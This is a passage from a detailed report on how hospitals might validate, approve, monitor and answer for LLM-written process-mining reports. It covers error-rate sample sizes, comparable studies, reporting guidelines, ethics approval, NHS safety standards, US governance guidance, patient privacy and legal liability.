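| 20 reports, 15 claims each | 300 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 60 reports, 5 randomly chosen claims each | 300 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 48 reports, 15 claims each | 720 | 300 | 1.0% |

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a pilot study should estimate the real value. If it is 0.3, the first sample would count as only 58 independent claims, and the upper limit would be about 5%.

These limits also assume that the clinicians notice every error. If they catch only half, each limit doubles. If they miss errors as often as the primary care doctors who edited AI-drafted replies did, the 2.4% limit would rise to about 7%. The team can plant known errors in a few extra reports to estimate how many its clinicians miss.

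Managers read whole reports, so the share of reports with at least one error matters too. If all 20 reports are free of errors, up to 14% of the tool's reports could still contain an error. The omission rate is calculated separately, as a share of the findings in the reference. With five important findings per log, 20 reports provide only 100 findings to check for omissions.

Comparing the LLM with human writers takes a larger sample unless their error rates differ widely. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 15%, a study needs about 137 independent claims from each group, or 22 reports from each after allowing for clustering. Detecting a difference between 2% and 4% takes about 1,140 independent claims from each group, or more than 180 reports. A study with 20 reports from each group that finds "no significant difference" therefore hasn't shown that the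 LLM is as accurate as an analyst.

### What comparable studies found

The three closest studies all went from text or speech to events, rather than from events to a report.

| Study | Material | How people checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardi and colleagues | 463 discharge letters from stroke patients in Alessandria | Physicians compared a random fifth of the traces with the letters | All the checked traces judged correct |
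| *Turning dialogues into event data* | 27 recorded home-nursing visits | Nurse researchers and computer scientists evaluated successive prompts | "Reasonable ability" |
| Noroozizadeh and Weiss | Ten published sepsis case reports | A program looked for each event in the text, and people read the cases it could not match | No hallucinations in 1,517 events |

The Alessandria result looks almost too good. The physicians found no errors in about 93 traces averaging 47 activities each, or more than 4,000 activities in total. In *CliniCIRCA*, people who checked timelines from hospital discharge summaries found errors in about 4% of events. The stroke task may have been easier, partly because the LLM had a list of standard activity names approved by medical experts, but the method of checking probably also contributed to the result. Leonardi and colleagues don't mention blinding or a reference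 made beforehand. A physician who reads a finished trace beside the letter can easily overlook a missing event. Building a timeline from the letter first gives the physician something to compare the trace with.

The physicians also checked the rules NotebookLM had extracted. They found no hallucinations, but three rules were incomplete and the diagnosis of bleeding in the brain received too little attention. One more round with a better prompt fixed these problems. Only 50 of the 161 rules could be tested on the log, because many of the others concerned prevention or needed data missing from the letters.

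Accurate traces and rules did not prevent misleading results. One rule recommended drugs to lower a fever, preferably paracetamol, and only 6% of the relevant traces followed it. The team found that 69% of the others were from patients with bacterial infections, whom doctors had treated with antibiotics, so most of the apparent failures were good care. An LLM given only the 6% figure might have written that the ward neglected fever, and physicians who had checked only the traces and rules would not have caught the mistake.

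A second rule led to a more useful finding. Patients with bleeding in the brain should be treated for high blood pressure, and have the effect of any blood thinners reversed, as soon as they reach the emergency room. This happened in 62% of the relevant traces. Most of the other patients got this treatment only on the neurological ward, which the team attributes to poor communication between the two departments. In one case, however, staff first treated the patient for an accident at home and recognised the stroke later. A validation study should check explanations for late treatment as carefully as the percentages.

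The scripts that test the rules also need checking. One rule sets a limit of six hours from the first symptoms for removing a blood clot. According to the published extract of its code, the script counts from the first recorded event if the trace has no time for the first symptoms. Suppose a patient arrives five hours after the symptoms began and has the procedure two hours later. If arrival is the first recorded event, the script counts two hours instead of seven and marks the case as conformant. Running the script on a small log with results worked out by hand would expose this error.

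In an earlier project by the same university group, *Checking Medical Process Conformance by Exploiting LLMs*, Leonardi, Montani and Striani (2025) had a medical expert check the extracted rules, then used logs from four hospitals to measure how well the hospitals followed them. The results are evidence about the hospitals' care, so to test the tool at another site, the team would have to measure its error rate in each hospital.

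The sepsis audit has the most checked events, 1,517, but two models produced them from the same ten case reports. If the correlation within a report were again 0.1, they would count as about 94 independent events, and the true hallucination rate could be as high as 3%. The program matched 1,352 events automatically by looking for their words in the source, and people read only the remaining 165. An automatic match doesn't prove that the event happened, because "pneumonia" also appears in a sentence that rules pneumonia out.

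Noroozizadeh and Weiss regard wrong times as a more common problem than invented findings. On 40 case reports with timelines written by clinicians, GPT-5 found 93% of the events, but half of its times were off by more than about four hours. A four-hour error hardly matters in a history that covers months, but it would make a report on emergency waiting times useless.

The LLMs also performed worse on 20 hospital discharge summaries. They matched 31% to 43% of the events there, compared with 53% to 79% for the same models on the case reports. Part of the drop came from a different reference, in which annotators had marked fragments and abbreviations as separate events. But Llama 3.3 also listed fewer events, averaging 120 per summary while the clinicians listed 195. A hospital that tests a tool at another site should use the same scoring rules in both places, or it won't be able to tell how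 much of a drop comes from the tool and how much from the scoring.

### What HealthProcessAI's planned study could show

Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues plan to test usability with 20–30 healthcare professionals and compare LLM-written reports with clinicians' own interpretations. They then want to use the system in hospitals and compare its findings with patient outcomes and process improvements.

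A group of 20 to 30 participants is large enough to find common usability problems. If one professional in ten misreads a chart, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 participants will do so, and a 96% chance with 30. Measuring how common the problem is takes more people. If 24 of 30 participants understand a report correctly, the true share of professionals who would understand it could plausibly be from 63% to 90%.

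The study also needs enough reports, however many people take part. If thirty people read reports on the same four cases, the error rate on a fifth would remain uncertain. The team could learn much more by spreading the same readers across more reports. If 24 professionals each read ten of 60 reports, every report would have four readers. With 15 claims per report and two minutes per claim, each person would spend about five hours reading. If nobody found an error, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.8%, assuming a correlation of 0.1 and readers who miss nothing.

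Comparing the LLM's interpretation with clinicians' interpretations could reveal omissions, provided the clinicians write theirs before they see the LLM's. They should also have access to the log. Otherwise they may misread the process map in the same way as the LLM, and their agreement would count in the tool's favour.

To test whether the reports improve decisions, which usability tests can't show, the team could randomly assign staff to get the process map alone, with an LLM-written report, or with an analyst's report. Each person would choose which delay to tackle, and experts who don't know which materials the person received would judge the choice. Some reports should contain planted errors so the team can measure how often staff act on them. With ten people in each group, the study could detect only very large differences.

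The later hospital studies are meant to measure the sensitivity and specificity of bottleneck detection. Sensitivity is the share of real bottlenecks that the reports identify, and specificity is the share of other steps that they do not flag. Measuring either requires a reliable list of the real bottlenecks, which few departments have. Simulated logs with delays planted at known points would be an easy way to start, though they lack the recording problems of real data.

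Measuring the effect on care is harder still, because a hospital is most likely to ask for a report after a bad winter, and waits would probably fall in spring even without one. Introducing the tool in several departments one after another, in random order, would give researchers a comparison group at each point. They would need to track waits and possible harms, such as blood cultures that no longer detect the bacterium. Even then, researchers studying only two or three departments could easily mistake a local change for an effect of the reports.

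### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a published study should disclose. TRIPOD-LLM is the main one for the first three stages of evidence. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues such guidelines, lists it for studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate an LLM. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and 14 of the main items apply to every study.

The DECIDE-AI guideline covers the first small-scale use of AI decision support in live care. Its 27 items include safety and human factors (how people work with the system). It fits a study where clinicians use generated reports to make real decisions, but not one where they only score old reports. CONSORT-AI is the guideline for randomised trials of the effect on care. It adds 11 items to the usual list for trials, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled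 Trials*. SPIRIT-AI is the equivalent for trial protocols, as *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* notes.

Many published studies omit details that a hospital would need. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) reviewed eight studies and found that none had published its prompts in full and only one referred to a reporting guideline for LLMs. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) checked 23 studies against TRIPOD-LLM and found that information on data and prompts was often incomplete. Because the prompt is part of a report generator, a hospital can't tell whether a supplier's results apply to its own version without seeing the prompt that was used.

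Researchers could follow every item of the TRIPOD-LLM checklist and still run a poor study, for example by testing only 20 reports that the developer had picked, but readers would at least be able to see that.

### When the study needs ethical approval

In England, whether a project counts as research depends largely on its purpose. Research is designed to produce knowledge that applies elsewhere, according to the Health Research Authority's *Understanding the difference between research and non-research activities*. A service evaluation assesses what standard a service achieves, and an audit checks whether the service meets a defined standard, but only research may allocate treatments at random.

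| Project | Likely status in England |
|---|---|
| Two clinicians check 20 reports to decide whether their own department may use the tool | Service evaluation |
| A manager checks whether every report had the reviews that hospital policy requires | Audit |
| A supplier and three hospitals measure an error rate that other hospitals can rely on | Research |
| Researchers randomly assign patients to the current sepsis pathway or a new one | Research |

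Service evaluations do not go to an NHS research ethics committee. Health and care teams are responsible for assessing them, according to the Health Research Authority's *Is my project research?*

The first project in the table may not count as a service evaluation. A service evaluation can involve only interventions that are well established in the service, and an LLM report generator may not be. The Health Research Authority's *Step 5* guidance for organisations that adopt new technology also treats technology development as research. A team that changes its prompt while testing the reports could therefore be doing research without realising it.

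The Health Research Authority accepts that it is unclear when AI-related activities count as research, and calls for greater clarity in *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). In its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), the authority promises an updated version of its online decision tool within two years.

The Health Research Authority has introduced a shorter application for research studies whose only participants are health service staff. A study in which clinicians score reports may qualify, but not if it also interviews patients about their waits.

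The closest published studies also differed in the approval they needed. Leonardi and colleagues obtained ethics committee approval to use anonymised discharge letters. Noroozizadeh and Weiss, in the United States, worked mostly with published case reports, and their review board decided the project was not human subjects research. Illueca-Fernandez and colleagues state that their public intensive-care data required no additional review. A hospital's own event log is closer to the discharge letters than to either public source.

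A project can also become research partway through, for instance if a department decides to offer the error rate it measured to other hospitals as evidence. Research needs approval before it starts, so a team that might want to do this should ask for advice before the clinicians score their first report.

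## Hospital approval, accountability and monitoring

Few hospitals will have a finished validation study when the first generated report reaches a committee. If the software is not a medical device, no regulator will have examined it either. The hospital itself then has to approve the tool, monitor it and answer for what staff do with its reports. In England, national safety standards cover part of that work, while American hospitals have voluntary guidance and privacy law.

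### England's clinical safety standards

NHS England publishes two safety standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy a system. Both can apply whether or not the system is a medical device. According to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), DCB0160 originally excluded medical devices, and the 2018 version added them. A hospital may therefore have to follow DCB0160 even if it has established that its report generator is not a medical device.

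Under DCB0129, makers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains. DCB0160 requires hospitals to assess and manage the risks of using the system. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the documents it expects from suppliers:

- a clinical risk management plan, which sets out who will assess the risks and how
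- a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could contribute to harm, with the controls for each
- a clinical safety case report, which argues from this evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated use

For the sepsis report, the supplier's hazard log would cover errors the software could make in any hospital. The hospital would add local hazards, such as a ward clerk entering all transfers at the end of the shift. A hospital that builds its own generator should expect to log both kinds of hazard.

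A monthly summary of waiting times for managers may not count as health IT, since NHS England's examples are patient records and clinical decision support. That argument is weak once a report can influence a care pathway. It is also easier to write a short hazard log than to justify not having one after an incident.

Health bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which means taking them into account and being able to justify any departure. This duty is weaker than some official descriptions suggest. NHS England calls the standards "mandatory" on its consultation page, and its *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as "legally required". Parliament strengthened the underlying law to "must comply" from 7 July 2025 and extended it to IT providers from 5 February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions of the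 standards to use these powers. Its consultation on the revisions closed on 11 September 2026.

The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, before hospitals had LLMs. In 11 focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers said AI governance was missing and wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live. A hospital could follow DCB0160 closely and still have no plan for a change of model.

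### One hazard, from cause to owner

Suppose a generated report on the invented sepsis department contains the sentence "Slow triage was the main cause of late antibiotics." The six patients waited a total of 475 minutes from arrival to antibiotic, and only 65 of those minutes came before triage. An LLM could make this mistake by reading the time on the arrow from triage to antibiotic as time spent on triage. A hazard-log entry might look like this:

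| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A report blames triage for late antibiotics when most of the delay comes afterwards |
| Cause | The LLM reads the wait after triage as the length of triage |
| Harm | Managers move a nurse from the treatment area to triage; patients with sepsis wait longer for an antibiotic, and some suffer organ damage or die |
| Likelihood without the control | One wrong staffing change per 30 reports |
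| Control | An analyst compares the waits before and after triage with every sentence about triage |
| Likelihood with the control | One wrong staffing change per 300 reports |
| Owner | The emergency department's lead nurse |

The first likelihood assumes that one report in ten contains the error, that reviewers miss it two-thirds of the time, and that the improvement group acts on half of the errors that get through:

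0.1 × 0.67 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

The two-thirds miss rate comes from primary care doctors who edited AI-drafted replies. The other two numbers are guesses, and the hospital should replace them with results from its own tests. If the analyst catches nine errors in ten, the likelihood falls tenfold, to about one in 300. Reviewers may read less carefully once they know an analyst has checked the report, but even if they missed every remaining error, the likelihood would be one in 200.

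None of this makes the harm less severe when it happens, so the clinical safety officer still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A further control could limit the harm, for example by moving the nurse for a two-week trial and checking each day how long patients wait after triage.

The hospital should define the columns of its hazard log before anyone fills them in. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026), by Safehand, a firm that trains safety officers, reports that people interpret "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls" in NHS England's template in many different ways. If one department counts the analyst's check as an existing control and another doesn't, their initial risks for the same hazard will differ tenfold.

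### American guidance and its 2026 additions

The Joint Commission accredits hospitals in the United States, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. In September 2025 they published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which covers administrative tools as well as clinical ones and includes "care quality management" among its examples. A process-mining report would therefore fall within its scope even if US law excludes the software from device regulation.

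Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. Each hospital should designate someone with technical expertise to lead its use of AI, and regularly update its board on uses, outcomes and possible harm. An existing quality or safety committee can do the work. Before buying a tool, the hospital should ask how the supplier tested it for the intended use and whether the supplier will validate it on a sample that represents local conditions. For the sepsis report, that sample would come from the department's own logs.

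How often a tool needs checking depends on how directly it affects decisions about care and what could go wrong. A report that helps an analyst explore data needs only periodic checks, while one that supports a new sepsis pathway needs checking much more often.

In 2026, CHAI released governance playbooks developed with more than 100 healthcare organisations, and in June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* states that the certification covers a hospital's governance, data management, monitoring and training, but does not validate individual AI products. A certified hospital may have good procedures for finding errors, but certification is not evidence that a particular report generator makes few errors.

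The partnership's guidance is voluntary, so *AI Governance in Health Care*, an article by the law firm Baker Donelson, overstates its force by calling the partnership "A New Standard of Care". A patient's lawyer could well cite the guidance, though, against a hospital that had ignored it. Written policies have little effect if staff don't know about them, and Healthcare Dive reports that many providers are unaware of their organisation's AI policies.

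American hospitals may soon get less information from suppliers because a proposed federal rule would stop requiring "model cards", standard descriptions of an AI product, in certified health software. California's attorney general opposed the change, according to HealthLeaders' *The Feds Want to Rollback AI Transparency Rules* (2026). Without model cards, a hospital would have to secure the same information in its contract.

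### The UK's National Commission: proposals and rules

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body set up by the MHRA, published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its main conclusion is that regulators should follow an AI product throughout its working life instead of relying on one approval at the start.

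The Commission's most important proposals for generated reports include a model of shared responsibility, in which contracts between makers and healthcare providers set out each side's risk controls. The Commission does not want frontline staff "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as HTN quotes it. It also proposes a readiness toolkit to help providers judge whether they can deploy an AI product safely, and wants closer scrutiny of software that makers themselves place in the lowest-risk device class, because regulators know little about its risks and benefits.

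The fourth is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to L-plates for learner drivers. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision while its maker collected evidence for full authorisation. This would help with software that counts as a medical device, such as a sepsis alarm, but would not apply to a report that only gives median waits.

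The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance did not create new duties for hospitals. The table shows the position in early December 2026 and is based partly on Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

| Measure | Status |
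|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160, 2018 versions | In force; health bodies must have regard to them |
| Binding versions of these standards | Likely in future revisions |
| Tests of how to monitor AI devices in use | MHRA opened applications on 6 October |
| Guidance on changes to AI devices | MHRA promised a draft by December 2026 |
| New rules on which software is a device, and in which class | Consultation due in 2027 |
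| Staged authorisation | Government is exploring it |
| Timetable for all 44 recommendations | Due by spring 2027 |

A hospital can already adopt some of this by contract, for example by requiring its supplier to announce model changes in advance and help investigate errors. Most of the Commission's work concerns medical devices, so a hospital whose report generator falls outside device law shouldn't assume that the new rules will cover it. The MHRA advises users of AI scribes that are not medical devices to consider what information and practices they need for safe deployment, and the same advice suits generated reports.

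### The record behind each report

If someone questions a report a year later, the hospital will need to reconstruct how it came about. Running the tool again will not do, because the output may differ and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. The record for the sepsis report might contain the following:

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Data extract | A copy of the 29 rows, the query that selected them, and the date and time of extraction |
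| Model | The exact version, its settings and the company that ran it |
| Prompt | The full text, including the process map and tables |
| Original output | The report before anybody edited it |
| Reviewers | Each person's name and role, and the claims they checked |
| Corrections | Every changed sentence, with the reason and evidence |
| Permitted use | Who may use the report, for what and until when |
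| Recipients | Everyone who received it, so that a correction can reach them |

The copy of the data is needed because hospital records change. If the laboratory adds patient E's missing blood culture a week later, the same query will no longer return "one patient without a recorded culture", and a correct report will look wrong. The copy contains patient data, so it belongs in a secure hospital system, not in the committee's shared folder.

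In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co similarly recommends that clinicians who use a chatbot in a patient's care record why they used it, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output and why they agreed with it. An improvement group that acts on a generated report could add to its minutes why it used the report and why it agreed with it.

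The American health lawyer Alaap Shah argues in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* that developers often control the evidence of how an AI system reached a recommendation, so hospitals need contracts that provide for audit rights, model logs and preservation of records. These terms are much easier to negotiate before signing than after an incident.

Readers see only the label, so it should state the permitted use as well as the report's limits:

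"An LLM wrote this report from the records of six patients with suspected sepsis. An analyst has checked the figures, but nobody has confirmed the explanations. The tool has not been clinically validated. The sepsis improvement group may use the report to choose which delays to examine, but nobody may use it to change treatment or decide any patient's care. This permission ends on 31 March, or earlier if the model, prompt or records system changes."

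The analyst should also mark each unconfirmed explanation within its own sentence, because people may copy a paragraph without the label. For example, the report could say, "A possible explanation, which nobody has checked, is that beds were short." Warnings alone still offer little protection against wrong advice.

### Monitoring and fresh reviews

Approval applies to a particular tool, data source and use, and a change to any of them can make earlier evidence worthless.

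| Change | Possible problem | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | New kinds of error | The accuracy test on stored logs |
| New prompt or template | The report starts to recommend treatment | The accuracy test and the check on device status |
| New records system or data-entry form | An event keeps its name but changes its meaning | The data owner's review and the hand-worked test log |
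| New department, readers or purpose | Errors have different consequences | The hazard log and the permitted use |
| A wrong report influenced a decision | Other reports contain the same error | A check of every report from that version |

Changes to the records system are easy to overlook because the report generator stays the same. Suppose the old system records the antibiotic time as when a nurse gave the drug, and the new one records it as when a doctor ordered it, 20 minutes earlier. In the invented department, the median wait would fall from 65 to 45 minutes although no patient got the drug sooner. A generated report might credit the staff with the improvement, and checking the figure against the new log would not reveal the mistake.

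The hospital needs to know about such changes in advance. Joint Commission and CHAI advise setting up a channel for suppliers to announce model updates that might require an unplanned check. The IT department should also give notice before it changes a form.

Some changes will happen without notice, so routine tests are still necessary. The guidance suggests comparing AI output with known parameters. An analyst could run the six-patient log through the tool every month and compare the report with the hand-worked figures. A new median of 35 minutes, for example, would show that something had changed.

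The number of corrections reviewers make can also help show whether the tool's performance has changed. A rise from two corrections in one report to five in the next could be chance, but the same rise in the average over ten reports would be worth investigating. A fall is harder to interpret, because the tool may have improved or reviewers may have become less careful. Planting errors in reports and checking whether reviewers catch them can help distinguish the two.

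When a wrong report affects care, staff should file it as a patient-safety incident. British clinicians can report faulty medical devices through the Yellow Card scheme, but many don't know it covers AI devices, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. If the report generator is not a medical device, the hospital's own incident system is the obvious place to file the incident. The Joint Commission and CHAI encourage American hospitals to share such events confidentially with an independent organisation so that others can learn from them.

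### Patient data and rare traces

Many hospitals would use an LLM that runs on another company's computers. The data may also pass through an intermediary, such as the OpenRouter service in HealthProcessAI. The hospital needs to know what data each company stores, how long it keeps the data, and whether it may train models on them.

Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI summarises American hospitals' duties under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. If identifiable patient information leaves the hospital, the recipient should sign a business associate agreement, and the hospital should send only the minimum necessary. HIPAA does not apply to properly de-identified data, but the guidance still recommends a contract that limits how the data can be used, forbids re-identification and gives the hospital a right to audit.

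If a hospital replaces the names in an event log with case numbers but can still link those numbers to patients, UK and EU data protection law still applies to the log. The hospital should involve its data protection officer before it sends any data, and will normally need a formal assessment of the privacy risks.

A trace can identify a patient even without a name. HealthProcessAI's infection case had 5,884 different traces for 7,131 patients, so at least 65% of the patients had a trace that nobody else shared. Someone who knows part of such a patient's history could find the matching row and learn the rest.

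A neighbour who knew just that patient E had refused a blood test could pick out E's trace, because it is the only one without a culture. In this small log, the neighbour would learn only the times at which E got an antibiotic and moved to the ward. In a full hospital log, the same trace might include a psychiatric referral or an HIV test.

Sending only a process map reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The arrow from antibiotic to blood culture covers one patient, so its median of 20 minutes is patient C's exact time. Hiding every arrow with fewer than five patients would protect C but leave only two of the map's seven arrows. Hiding only some of these arrows can also fail. If the map shows that six patients reached triage and four went straight on to a blood culture, anyone can work out by subtraction that two did something else.

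Rare traces can still be clinically important, so the best compromise is probably to withhold them from the outside LLM and have an analyst review them inside the hospital. The report's label should then mention the omission. Another option is to run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on the hospital's own computers. Patient data then stay inside the hospital, but the hospital has to secure and maintain the system and test whether the model's reports are good enough.

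### Who answers for a decision

Suppose the improvement group believes the report about slow triage and moves a nurse. A patient with sepsis then waits two hours for an antibiotic and suffers organ damage. The LLM cannot be legally responsible, because English law does not treat AI as a legal person.

The best recent guide to English law on liability for AI harms is a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts led by one of England's most senior judges. The statement is not legally binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). According to Clyde & Co's account, an NHS trust that deploys AI diagnostic tools keeps a duty of care to patients that it cannot delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. The trust is also liable for employees who use AI negligently.

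A court judging an individual professional would ask what a reasonable person in the same role would have done, and would hear expert evidence. Failing to understand the tool or check its output counts against the user. The people who approved the nurse's move would be in a better position if they could show that an analyst had checked the waits than if they had relied on the summary alone.

The patient would also have to prove that the mistake caused the harm, which may be difficult. A lawyer for the trust could argue that the patient would have waited just as long if the nurse had not been moved, or that the organ damage had begun before arrival. The stored report and minutes would show why the group moved the nurse, but not what would have happened if the nurse had stayed.

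Several questions remain open:

- **A reasonable decision based on a wrong report.** If staff checked the report properly and still missed the error, the trust would argue that nobody was negligent. It is unclear how a court would reconcile that defence with the trust's own duty to its patients.
- **The supplier's liability for a defect.** The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but stand-alone software may not count as a product. Clyde & Co expects the Law Commission to consult on changing this.
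- **Decisions about a whole service.** Clyde & Co's examples are mostly about clinicians treating individual patients. A committee that redesigns a department from last year's data is a less familiar kind of defendant.

SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's conclusion that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without special legislation. But according to Browne Jacobson, between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents to the National Commission's call for evidence considered the legal framework insufficient or saw significant gaps in it. They answered before the Taskforce published its statement, which may have settled some of their doubts but cannot settle all of them, because courts have so far applied existing legal principles to few AI cases.

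US law on AI in health care is changing state by state. Manatt's *The Six AI Policy Issues From Q1 That Matter Most* (2026) counts more than 250 bills in 43 states and lists the division of liability between developers and deployers among their main topics. A hospital group that works in several states may therefore face different rules for the same language-model report.

A contract can settle whether the hospital or its supplier pays for a claim. Clyde & Co recommends strong indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses, and advises insurers to state clearly whether their policies cover AI. A hospital should check its indemnity and its insurance before it lets a report influence care. An indemnity from a small supplier may be worth little if a claim exceeds what the company can pay.

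Inside the hospital, each decision also needs one named owner. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), from HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, supports shared responsibility but also calls for clear lines of accountability. Without them, the analyst and the clinicians may each assume that the other has checked the explanation. The manager who can order and reverse the nurse's move should own that decision. The analyst is accountable for the figures and each reviewer for the claims they marked as checked, but none of them should be accountable for a staffing decision they had no power to stop.
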